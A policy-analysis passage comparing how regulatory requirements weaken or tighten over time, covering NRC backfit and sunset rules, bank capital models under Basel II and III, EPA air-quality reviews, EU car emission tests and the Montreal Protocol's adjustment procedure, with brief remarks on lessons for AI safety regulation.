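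Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) also lists a sunset rule as complete. The text of the backfit rule had not changed by mid-July 2026. However, faster licensing makes the backfit rule more important, because the rule protects whatever the NRC has approved. If a quick review misses a possible improvement, the agency will later have to justify the cost of adding it, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection or compliance.

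The NRC may also have fewer people to do that work. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. In November, the NRC narrowed the role of its independent committee of reactor safety advisers, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

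The July schedule compiled by Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the proposal closest to backfitting as due to become final on 29 December 2026. The executive order asked for "stringent thresholds" before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could demand design changes during construction. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* applies this part of the order to plants that use a pre-approved design or a factory manufacturing licence. Nearly all operating American reactors hold an older kind of licence and would be unaffected.

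Much of the detail in this part of the proposal concerns changes that owners want to make. Owners could depart from some approved design descriptions without asking the NRC if the change met certain safety criteria. The agency cites the construction of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, where it had to review many changes that had little effect on safety. One provision is stricter than the present rule because it would require owners to consider a wider range of severe-accident equipment before making such changes.

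The proposal would also let the NRC renew operating licences for more than the current limit of 20 years at a time. More backfits would pass the cost test if plants ran longer, because each would protect the public for more years, but the NRC would review ageing plants for renewal less often. Owners could also switch to some new methods of safety analysis without prior NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their computer models.

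## Requirements met through the firm's own models: Basel II and after

The NRC uses its own estimates of accident risk when it decides whether a backfit is worth the cost. In banking, regulators have let the largest firms supply the estimates. Under Basel II, an international agreement published in 2004, a bank could use its internal models, once a supervisor had approved them, to help work out how much capital it had to hold. A requirement of this kind can weaken without anyone amending it, because the firm's estimates can fall.

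### Capital and fixed risk weights

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. Suppose a bank has lent $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders. It can lose up to $8 on its loans and still repay the depositors in full. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit on a smaller investment is a higher return. If the bank fails, the government may also bear part of the loss, through deposit insurance or a rescue. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

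The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. Its agreements take legal effect only when governments write them into their own rules. Basel I sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of that total. A rich country's government bonds had a weight of 0%, most home mortgages 50% and company loans 100%, so $100 of each required $0, $4 and $8 of capital.

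Supervisors could check this arithmetic easily, but the groups were crude. A loan to a profitable multinational required the same $8 as a loan to a company close to bankruptcy. Because the weaker company paid more interest, banks had a reason to choose the riskier loans within each group.

Basel II let banks either keep a standard approach much like Basel I or use their own models to estimate the risk of each borrower. The Committee wanted safer loans to need less capital and riskier ones more. It also designed the model-based approach to require slightly less capital on average, as compensation for the expense of building the models.

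### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

Banks supply the estimates, but the Committee wrote the formula that converts them into capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains its inputs:

- **Probability of default (PD):** the average share of borrowers with a given rating who default within a year.
- **Loss given default (LGD):** the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover after a default.
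- **Exposure at default (EAD):** the amount the borrower owes when it defaults, including any credit it is likely to draw beforehand.
- **Maturity (M):** the remaining life of the loan in years.

In the simpler version of the model-based approach, the bank estimates only the PD and regulators set standard values for the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank estimates those too.

In an average year, the bank expects to lose PD × LGD on each dollar lent, which it should cover from its income and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is for larger losses. The formula takes the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, subtracts the average year's loss, and adjusts the result for maturity. In symbols, the capital required per dollar lent is

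K = [LGD × N(G(PD)/√(1 − R) + √(R/(1 − R)) × G(0.999)) − PD × LGD] × m.

N is the normal distribution function, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse. The Committee fixed the rules for calculating R, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and m, the maturity adjustment. G(PD) represents how badly a borrower must do before it defaults, and the term with G(0.999) moves that threshold to reflect a terrible year for the whole economy.

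For a company loan with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, R is about 0.19. The chance of default rises from 1% in an average year to about 14% in the terrible one. The bank would then lose 45% of 14%, or 6.3% of the loan. Subtracting the average loss of 0.45% leaves about 5.9%, and multiplying by the maturity adjustment of 1.26 gives 7.4%. The bank therefore needs about $7.40 of capital per $100 lent, compared with $8 under Basel I.

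The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists risk weights for a range of estimates. Multiplying them by 8% shows how much capital a bank saves by halving its estimate for a loan of this kind.

| Change in estimated PD | Capital per $100 before | Capital per $100 after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | $15.45 | $11.99 | 22% |
| 2% to 1% | $9.19 | $7.39 | 20% |
| 1% to 0.5% | $7.39 | $5.57 | 25% |
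| 0.1% to 0.05% | $2.37 | $1.57 | 34% |

The proportional saving is largest for the safest borrowers, whose estimates are also the hardest to check. Suppose a bank gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 0.05% when the true figure is 0.1%. On average, one borrower will default each year, instead of the predicted one every two years. But the chance of seeing at most one default in a given year is 91% if the estimate is right and 74% if it is wrong. A supervisor would need many years of data to tell the difference, and even more because defaults cluster in recessions.

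### The German evidence

German banks moved to the new approach in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) could compare loans under both sets of rules in *The limits of model-based regulation*. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use models, and these accounted for about half of the loans. Each of the 45 submitted a plan to transfer its loan portfolios over up to five years. Supervisors had to approve the model for each portfolio, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years.

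During the transition, the same bank therefore had some loans under the model-based approach and others under the standard one. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for the first group affected its capital requirement.

The most informative comparison involves firms that borrowed from two of these banks, where one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was in a portfolio awaiting approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, which does not depend on the terms of either loan. Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the bank's capital requirement. For the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting this difference would raise the requirement from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100 of unsecured lending.

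The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers in the approved portfolios defaulted than the banks had predicted. In a 2014 version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported a gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The same banks' estimates for loans awaiting approval matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the extra risk. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the model-based approach and 7.9% on the others, and a difference remained when comparing loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its own low risk estimate would have little reason to charge more. This evidence is less direct than the default figures because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records and company accounts, which they could do for only a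 small part of the sample. Lenders may also charge more for other reasons, such as weak competition.

The shortfall was largest where low estimates saved the most capital. The table divides the loans under the model-based approach into four equal groups, from the lowest estimated PD to the highest.

| Group | Actual default rate relative to the estimate | Capital per €100, using the estimates | Capital per €100, using actual default rates |
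|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest PD | almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest PD | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks. However, larger banks in the group underestimated risk less than smaller ones, which does not fit a simple explanation that the most powerful banks gained most from low estimates.

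The underestimation of risk was concentrated in new lending. Banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after Basel II began than on loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that were hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers. Banks do not seem to have cut their existing estimates when a portfolio moved to the model-based rules. Supervisors would probably have noticed such cuts.

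Supervisors could not easily detect this. Many banks had more than 100 models, and supervisors assessed them one at a time, with too few defaults in each to prove a bias. They also did not see the interest rates on individual loans. A regulator can look for such mismatches between what a firm reports and how it acts only if it has access to information about both. This applies to banks and to AI developers that assess their own systems.

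The weaker requirement also came to cover a larger share of lending, because banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Most small banks could not afford the approach, so the reform helped large banks gain market share.

### Innocent explanations and a second test

Defenders of internal models point out that estimates should differ between banks, because banks hold different assets. A Basel Committee exercise in 2013 attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in large banks' average risk weights for credit to differences in their assets, and the rest to differences in how banks and supervisors worked. A low average risk weight is therefore not proof of manipulation. But differences in assets do not explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same firm, or why the lower estimate usually appeared where it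 saved capital.

The economic cycle may also explain part of the difference in accuracy between the two groups of loans. Models based on past data tend to predict too few defaults in a downturn, and the German data begin in one. The difference narrowed from 1.6 percentage points in 2008 to 1.0 in 2012. But it persisted through the recovery, and the downturn did not make the banks' estimates too low for loans awaiting approval.

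Honest banks could also have produced some of the bias. If firms borrow from whichever bank judges them most favourably, new loans will tend to carry optimistic risk estimates even when no bank means to mislead the supervisor. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but doubt that it explains all of the bias, since an honestly optimistic bank would be expected to charge less interest than these banks did. In either case, the banks held too little capital for the risks they took.

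Their paper cites three studies with similar findings in other settings. One of them, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017), examined models for assets that banks trade, such as shares and bonds. Each day, such a model produces a figure that the bank's losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or two or three times in a trading year. Supervisors count the days when losses exceed the figure and can raise the bank's requirement if there are five or more in a year. Begley and colleagues found that after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figures more often in the next quarter. Underreporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress. Banks thus underreported risk even where supervisors received a new test result every day, which makes it harder to attribute the German findings to sparse data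 alone.

### More capital, and limits on the models

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 led the Basel Committee to raise its capital requirements. Under Basel III, agreed in 2010, the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, rose from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. The Committee added a buffer of 2.5%, and a bank that dips into it must restrict dividends and bonuses. It also excluded weaker forms of capital and required more from the largest banks.

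These changes still relied on the banks' own estimates. If a bank's models underestimate its risk-weighted assets by half, a 7% requirement amounts to only 3.5% of the true figure. The Committee therefore added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires Tier 1 capital (mostly common equity) of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 of assets with an average risk weight of 25%. Basel III's risk-weighted rule requires Tier 1 capital of 8.5%, including the buffer, so the bank would need $21.25. The leverage ratio requires $30, and the bank cannot lower that figure by reducing its risk estimates. But the leverage ratio shares a disadvantage with Basel I. A bank bound by it needs as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so it has a reason to choose the loan.

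The Committee tightened the rules on banks' own models in December 2017. It raised the lowest probability of default that a bank may use for a company loan from 0.03% to 0.05%, which increases the minimum capital for the example loan from $1.16 to $1.57 per $100. It also barred banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for large companies. The most important change was the output floor, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would produce.

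If a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standard approach gives 100, the bank must use the floor of 72.5. At 8%, its capital requirement rises from 4 to 5.8. If its models gave 80, it would use 80 and the floor would have no effect.

The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so estimates for some portfolios can still be very low. Suppose a bank has two portfolios, each worth 100 under the standard approach, and its models give 50 for one and 95 for the other. The total is 145, which is 72.5% of 200, so the floor adds nothing. In the German group with the lowest estimates, a floor on those loans alone would have required €5.80 per €100, assuming a standard weight of 100%. That is close to the €6.10 based on actual default rates, but a floor on the bank's total could have required much less for those loans.

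Basel II also started with a floor, set as a percentage of the requirement under Basel I. According to the Basel Committee, the floor for the simpler model-based approach began at 95% at the end of 2006 and fell to 80% two years later. The Committee meant this floor to be temporary but extended it during the crisis, though countries applied it unevenly. The 2017 floor is permanent but lower, and is measured against the newer standard approach.

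Behn and colleagues thought their results supported these limits. But in a summary for the Cato Institute, they objected that Basel III still relied on models and made the rules more complex. They thought simpler and more transparent rules would work better.

### Delays and the American reversal

Countries were supposed to begin phasing in the output floor in 2022 and finish in 2027. The Basel Committee postponed both dates by a year during the pandemic. The European Union started in January 2025, at 50%, with the full 72.5% due in 2030. Britain moved its planned start from 2025 to 2026 and then to January 2027, partly to wait for clarity about American plans. *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a later review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), notes that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. When one country delays, the others have more reason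 to delay too.

In July 2023, US regulators proposed to stop the largest banks from using internal models for credit risk and to raise capital requirements. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) puts the estimated increase at 16% for the affected bank holding companies. Banks lobbied hard against the plan. In 2024, the Federal Reserve outlined a smaller increase of 9% for the largest banks, but it adopted neither version.

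The proposals of March 2026 keep the ban on internal credit models but lower the amount of capital banks must hold. According to Holland & Knight, the largest banks would calculate credit risk with a single standardised method, and the common equity they must hold would fall by up to an estimated 4.8%. The estimated reductions are 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for community banks. For every $100 the largest banks must hold now, they would have needed about $116 under the 2023 plan and would need about $95 under the new one, although the estimates cover slightly different groups of banks.

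Proof would therefore become stronger while the required level of capital fell. A supervisor can check a standard risk weight far more easily than a bank's estimate, but the weight can still be too low. Coverage would expand in one area and shrink in another. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a new requirement for credit lines that banks can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. Banks now need no capital for these lines but would have to hold some against 10% of the unused amount, and they have asked regulators to reconsider. Fewer banks would have to meet the separate requirements for trading risk, because the threshold would rise from $1 billion of trading assets and liabilities to $5 billion.

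The proposed US ban on internal models would improve proof less than it appears to. The largest US banks already calculate their requirement with both their own models and the standard approach, and must meet the stricter result. The proposal would end the model calculation, which can only raise their requirement above the standard figure. In Europe, where a model can reduce a bank's requirement to the output floor, the same ban would do much more to limit biased estimates.

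The proposed cut to current requirements would be a rollback, though it would leave most of the increase made after 2008 in place. Dropping the 2023 plan was not a rollback, because its higher requirements had never taken effect.

US regulators also use their own models in the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The result sets part of the bank's capital requirement. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) completed changes meant to make the test more transparent and its results less volatile. The board voted 6–1 to seek comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders will be able to find errors in the models, but banks may also learn which assets the test treats too leniently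 and buy more of them. Behn and colleagues similarly doubted that models built by supervisors would solve the problem they found in Germany, because banks adapt to any fixed rule.

The March proposals were still not final in early December 2026. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the proposals contained no deadline for banks to comply. In November the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, had met secretly with bank executives about the rules. The Fed argued that the suit was premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote on the final version by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

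## Review duties and expiry dates in national law

The Basel Committee put firm limits on banks' internal models only after a financial crisis. A legislature can try to avoid waiting for a crisis by writing a duty to review, a duty to revise or a sunset clause into the law. These provisions have different effects if nobody acts.

Suppose a law limits the lead in toys to 100 parts per million. A duty to review requires the agency to re-examine the limit within five years but allows it to keep the limit unchanged. If the agency does nothing, the limit stays at 100, though someone may be able to sue to force a review. A duty to revise requires the agency to change the limit if a stated condition holds, for example if new studies find harm below 100. If the agency does nothing, the limit still stays at 100, but a court could order the agency to write a new one. A sunset clause ends the limit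 after five years unless the agency renews it, so if the agency does nothing, toys have no lead limit. Some regimes combine these provisions. For example, British nuclear operators must review their plants every ten years and make reasonably practicable improvements.

### How often agencies carry out planned reviews

Presidents Carter (1978), Reagan (1981), George H. W. Bush (1992) and later Clinton all told US agencies to re-examine their old rules. McCray and colleagues found a public account of the results only for Bush's order, which gave agencies 90 days to look for unnecessary rules. Murray Weidenbaum, a Republican economic adviser, later wrote that it was hard to identify specific changes that resulted even from that order.

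McCray and colleagues started their survey from a 1996 summary of that exercise, which covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only 11 candidates. They found 12 more by asking lawyers and officials, and added nine government-wide measures, for a total of 32. They then applied two tests. To pass the first, an initiative had to have really taken place and to have changed the substance of rules rather than just paperwork. More than half of the 32 failed. To pass the second, the government had to have committed in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch, and to have organised new research or fact-finding for that purpose. Only five initiatives passed both tests.

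Six of the failures were policy statements promising reviews every two, three or five years. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had ever carried out any of these reviews. Agencies may have done some without leaving a public record, but those reviews would then have had few visible results.

Other initiatives failed because they included only half of the process. In what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning, agencies altered or dropped rules without trying to find out what the rules had achieved. In learning without changing, agencies studied their rules but made no evident attempt to adjust them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published a series of evaluations of its past road safety rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used an evaluation to revise a rule.

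The five successes concerned air quality, aviation safety, the monitoring of approved drugs, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Not all followed a fixed schedule. In aviation, accidents start the process. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them, and Congress made the board independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's decisions. The human nutrition standards followed a cycle of about five years until the programme lost its core funding in 1995. After that, reviewers had to find sponsors for each new study.

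The sample was not random, so five in 32 is not a reliable success rate. But McCray and colleagues were looking for successes, so finding only five suggests that successes are rare. They also found that the pressure for these arrangements came from outside the agencies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, suggests why few people inside a regime ask for regular revision. Firms expect revisions to make rules stricter, while regulators worry that reopening a rule will encourage demands for deregulation.

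### The five-year review of air quality standards

The air quality programme is the most fully developed of the five. EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress ordered it to review all the limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. According to McCray and colleagues, Congress added this duty at the last minute, when the House and Senate reconciled their bills.

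The D.C. Circuit described the procedure in a 2026 opinion, reproduced as FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

1. EPA staff compile the latest research on a pollutant's effects.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, reviews the existing limit and recommends any changes, about a year before EPA's own deadline.
3. The head of EPA decides whether to keep or change the limit. It must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and EPA may not consider costs.
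4. If the decision differs in any important respect from the committee's advice, EPA must explain why.

EPA has often missed the review deadline. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when it does, and McCray and colleagues found several reviews that began only after such lawsuits. For example, a judge set the timetable for the 1997 decision after the American Lung Association sued. A court can order EPA to finish a review but cannot choose the limit.

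The table lists EPA's decisions on particles in the air, with limits for the yearly average in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

| Year of decision | Years since the previous one | Main yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 75, for all suspended particles |
| 1987 | 16 | 50, for particles up to 10 micrometres across (PM10) |
| 1997 | 10 | 15, for particles up to 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5) |
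| 2006 | 9 | Unchanged, though EPA lowered the daily limit |
| 2012 | 6 | 12, for PM2.5 |
| 2020 | 8 | Unchanged |
| 2024 | 4 | 9, for PM2.5 |

The first three limits apply to different particles, so their numbers are not comparable. EPA changed the measure because studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. Much of that research was done because a review was coming. Congress gave EPA more money for the research than the agency had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences helped plan a ten-year programme to fill the gaps in knowledge that mattered most for the next decision. McCray and colleagues argue that researchers and their funders have little reason to keep studying a rule presented as permanent.

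EPA and OSHA both adopted limits in 1971. EPA has since tightened its particle standards five times, whereas most of OSHA's limits have never changed. The review duty probably explains part of this difference, but OSHA, unlike EPA, must also show that a new limit is affordable and that the old one leaves a significant risk. Particles also matter far more than most workplace chemicals. Estimates cited by McCray and colleagues imply that controlling particles provided about two-thirds of the benefits of all US regulation, which helps explain why Congress paid for the research.

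A review does not always lead to a stricter limit. EPA has relaxed some of its air quality standards and has not changed its main carbon monoxide limit since 1971. That limit may have been adequate, since concentrations have fallen far below it in most places.

### The soot standard in court

In 2020 the advisory committee could not agree whether the PM2.5 limit of 12 µg/m³ was strict enough, and EPA kept it. The Biden administration reopened the question early and replaced most of the committee. The new members all agreed that the limit should be lower, and a majority recommended 8 to 10. EPA chose 9 in March 2024. It estimated that the change would save 4,500 lives a year, according to The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026).

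Industry groups and several states sued. Under President Trump, EPA first said it would write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the 2024 rule, arguing that an early revision needed the same thorough review as a five-yearly one. If the court had agreed, the limit would have returned to 12 without a new proposal, public comments or new scientific findings. The judges unanimously rejected this argument on 26 June 2026 (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). They reasoned that Congress had added the five-year duty to stop standards falling behind the science, not to prevent earlier revisions.

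The ruling could also make a rollback easier. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current EPA can now reconsider the limit early without a full review. The agency would still have to give scientific reasons for a higher limit, and could not justify it by the cost of meeting the current one.

Meanwhile, the stricter limit has had little of its intended effect. EPA must first designate the areas that exceed it, and states must then plan how to clean them up. A monitor in Liberty, near Pittsburgh, recorded an average of 11.6 µg/m³, which met the old limit but exceeds the new one. EPA missed its designation deadline of 7 February 2026, and a federal judge in California then ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). EPA had appealed by September (Lotshaw, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine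 Soot Standard Compliance*, 2026), but the order still stood in mid-November (Jones, *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path*, 2026). A legal duty to review a limit therefore achieves much less if officials can delay the steps that put a new limit into effect.

### European car emissions: stricter limits and a weak test

The European Union has revised its car emission limits regularly since the early 1990s. Its numbered Euro standards cover several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Legislators adopted Euro 3 and 4 together in 1998, and Euro 5 and 6 together in 2007, so the second stage of each pair took effect without another vote. The table compares the limits for diesel cars with rough averages from road measurements.

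| Standard | Start date for new types of car | NOx limit (g/km) | NOx on the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.50 | About 1.0 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.25 | About 0.8 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.18 | About 0.8 |
| Early Euro 6 | 2014 | 0.08 | About 0.6 |

The emissions limit for diesels fell by 84% from Euro 3 to Euro 6, but emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. Euro 3 diesels emitted about twice their limit, and early Euro 6 diesels emitted about seven times theirs.

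The weakness was in the test manufacturers used to show that a car complied. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory for 20 minutes, at mild temperatures and with gentle acceleration. Manufacturers knew the exact pattern of speeds in advance and could design engines to do well on it. In September 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had gone further by installing software that recognised the test and reduced emissions only during it. Many other manufacturers' cars also polluted far more on the road than in the test, often because their emission controls worked less in cool weather.

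The 2007 regulation required the European Commission to keep emissions tests under review and to adapt them if they no longer reflected real driving, but it set no deadline. This was eight years before the Volkswagen scandal, which people often credit with bringing in on-road testing. In 2011, the Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars emitted several times the limit on the road. National governments approved a procedure for on-road tests in May 2015, four months before the scandal, but did not agree how much a car could emit in them until October, when it was much harder to delay.

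From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test in ordinary traffic with measuring equipment on board. Diesel cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit of 0.08 g/km, or 0.168 g/km. The permitted multiple fell to 1.43 in 2020 and 1.1 in 2023. Roadside measurements have since found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under these rules than from early Euro 6 models, although the laboratory limit stayed the same.

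Euro 7, adopted in 2024, keeps that limit too. The Commission had proposed 0.06 g/km for cars, and the European Parliament at first supported this. National governments insisted on keeping the Euro 6 limit, and Parliament accepted it in the final compromise. The new standard mainly widens coverage. It limits particles from brakes for the first time, counts smaller exhaust particles and sets minimum lifetimes for the batteries of electric cars. The regulation set start dates of 29 November 2026 for new types of car and 29 November 2027 for all new cars.

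### Expiry dates at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and several other agencies to add expiry dates to many of their regulations. The NRC concluded in *The Sunset Rule* (2025) that the vast majority of its regulations fell outside the order, mainly because they belonged to its licensing system or were necessary for public safety.

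The NRC therefore gave expiry dates mostly to obsolete or duplicate provisions, including a type of hearing that nobody had ever used and rules for an outdated way of enriching uranium. These provisions will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC asks the public about their costs and benefits and then extends them, by up to five years at a time. Some future NRC rules will also have to include an expiry date, but not rules that a statute requires or that form part of the licensing system.

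One provision on the list concerned safety directly. Since 2009, applicants for new reactors have had to show that the core would stay cooled, or the containment intact, if a large airliner hit the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had planned to let this requirement lapse with the others, but withdrew it from the list after critical comments (NRC, *The Sunset Rule*, 2026). In April it gave the requirement a separate expiry date of 8 April 2027. According to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), the agency had always regarded the requirement as going beyond what was needed for adequate protection, and now thought that its costs outweighed its benefits because companies were planning many more reactors. It also argued that airport security had improved and that another rule covered some of the same dangers. Critics feared that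 the change would leave plants without adequate protection.

The backfit rule does not cover removing a requirement, so letting one lapse would be easier than restoring it. If the aircraft requirement lapsed and the NRC later restored it, the agency would probably have to justify applying it to any plant licensed in the meantime.

This is still a mild test of sunset clauses, because the NRC left them out of nearly all its important rules. The agency is using ordinary rulemaking for its main overhaul of reactor licensing, a 553-page proposal described in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Expiry dates on the important rules would be riskier, because renewal takes staff time and an understaffed agency could lose a requirement it wanted to keep.

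### Which way a deadline pushes

An expiry date can also increase protection if it applies to a permission instead of a requirement. The EU's chemicals law sets a "sunset date" for some hazardous substances, after which companies may not use them without specific authorisation. The date for trichloroethylene, the solvent that OSHA still allows at 100 parts per million, was 21 April 2016. Companies that had applied in time could keep using it while they waited for a decision, so official delays still benefited them.

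| Legal device | If nobody acts | Who has to act to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to review by a set date | The requirement stays the same | Supporters of change, who may be able to sue for a review |
| Duty to revise with no set date | The requirement stays the same | Supporters of change, who must show that the duty already applies |
| Stricter stage adopted in advance | The requirement tightens | Opponents, who must change the law |
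| Expiry date on a requirement | The requirement disappears | Supporters, who must get it renewed |
| Expiry date on a permission | The permission ends | The firm that wants to keep it |

The EU's AI Act contains review duties, which at least give supporters of stricter rules a date to work towards. A law requiring safety cases could go further by making each approval expire after a year or two while leaving the requirement itself in place. A developer would then need a new approval to keep its system on the market, and the regulator could ask for evidence it had not known to request the first time. If the requirement itself expired, developers who disliked it would only have to block its renewal.

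## Scheduled strengthening in treaties: the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement

When a national agency ignores a duty to review its rules, a court can order it to act. Treaties rarely have an equivalent, because governments are bound only by what they accept. Two environmental treaties nevertheless included plans to strengthen their commitments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 covers greenhouse gases. Many of the negotiators knew that the first commitments under each treaty were too weak. Within five years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had replaced a 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Ten years after the Paris Agreement, national pledges still fall far short of its goal.

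### What the 1987 terms would have achieved

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Richer countries agreed to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level in 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below from 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer. The United States had wanted a nearly complete phase-out and the European Community a cap, so 50% was a compromise. Production could fall by less than consumption. The original terms, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), let a country exceed its production limit by up to 15% of its 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries.

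A 50% cut could not stop CFCs from building up, because they stay in the air for decades. Suppose the atmosphere holds 20 units of a CFC, factories and old equipment release 1 unit a year, and 1% of the stock breaks down each year. The stock grows by 0.8 units in the first year. If emissions are halved, it still grows by 0.3 units, and it will eventually reach 50 units. Emissions have to fall by 80% to keep the stock at 20. Even if emissions stop completely, the stock takes about 70 years to halve. These proportions are roughly right for the most common CFC in the late 1980s.

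Detailed models gave a similar result. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that chlorine in the stratosphere would roughly triple by 2075 even if every country joined the protocol, partly because it left out several chlorinated chemicals. Later international assessments found that the 1987 terms would only have delayed the rise by a decade or more. The projections showed a lasting fall in chlorine only when they included the changes the parties agreed in Copenhagen in 1992.

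### How the Montreal parties tightened their schedule

The protocol provides a procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already covers.

1. **Assessment.** Under Article 6, expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs at least every four years, starting in 1990.
2. **Proposal.** The treaty's secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
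3. **Decision.** The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment as a last resort, according to Article 2(9), reproduced in *Montreal Protocol*.
4. **Effect.** The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. As *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* explains, it normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

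No national parliament has to ratify the change. A government that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty.

In the original text, the countries voting for an adjustment also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Cancelling the planned 50% cut required a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of consumption. The rules were therefore a mild ratchet, because the cut would happen by default and further tightening needed somewhat less support than cancelling it.

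The London Amendment of 1990, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of other parties, so that neither group could impose a stricter schedule on the other. If 140 developing countries and 50 others voted, an adjustment would need 127 votes in total, including at least 71 from the first group and 26 from the second. By most accounts, the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have discouraged individual countries from holding out.

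The CFC schedule for richer countries changed quickly.

| Meeting | Cuts from the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 and 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 and 100% from 1996 |

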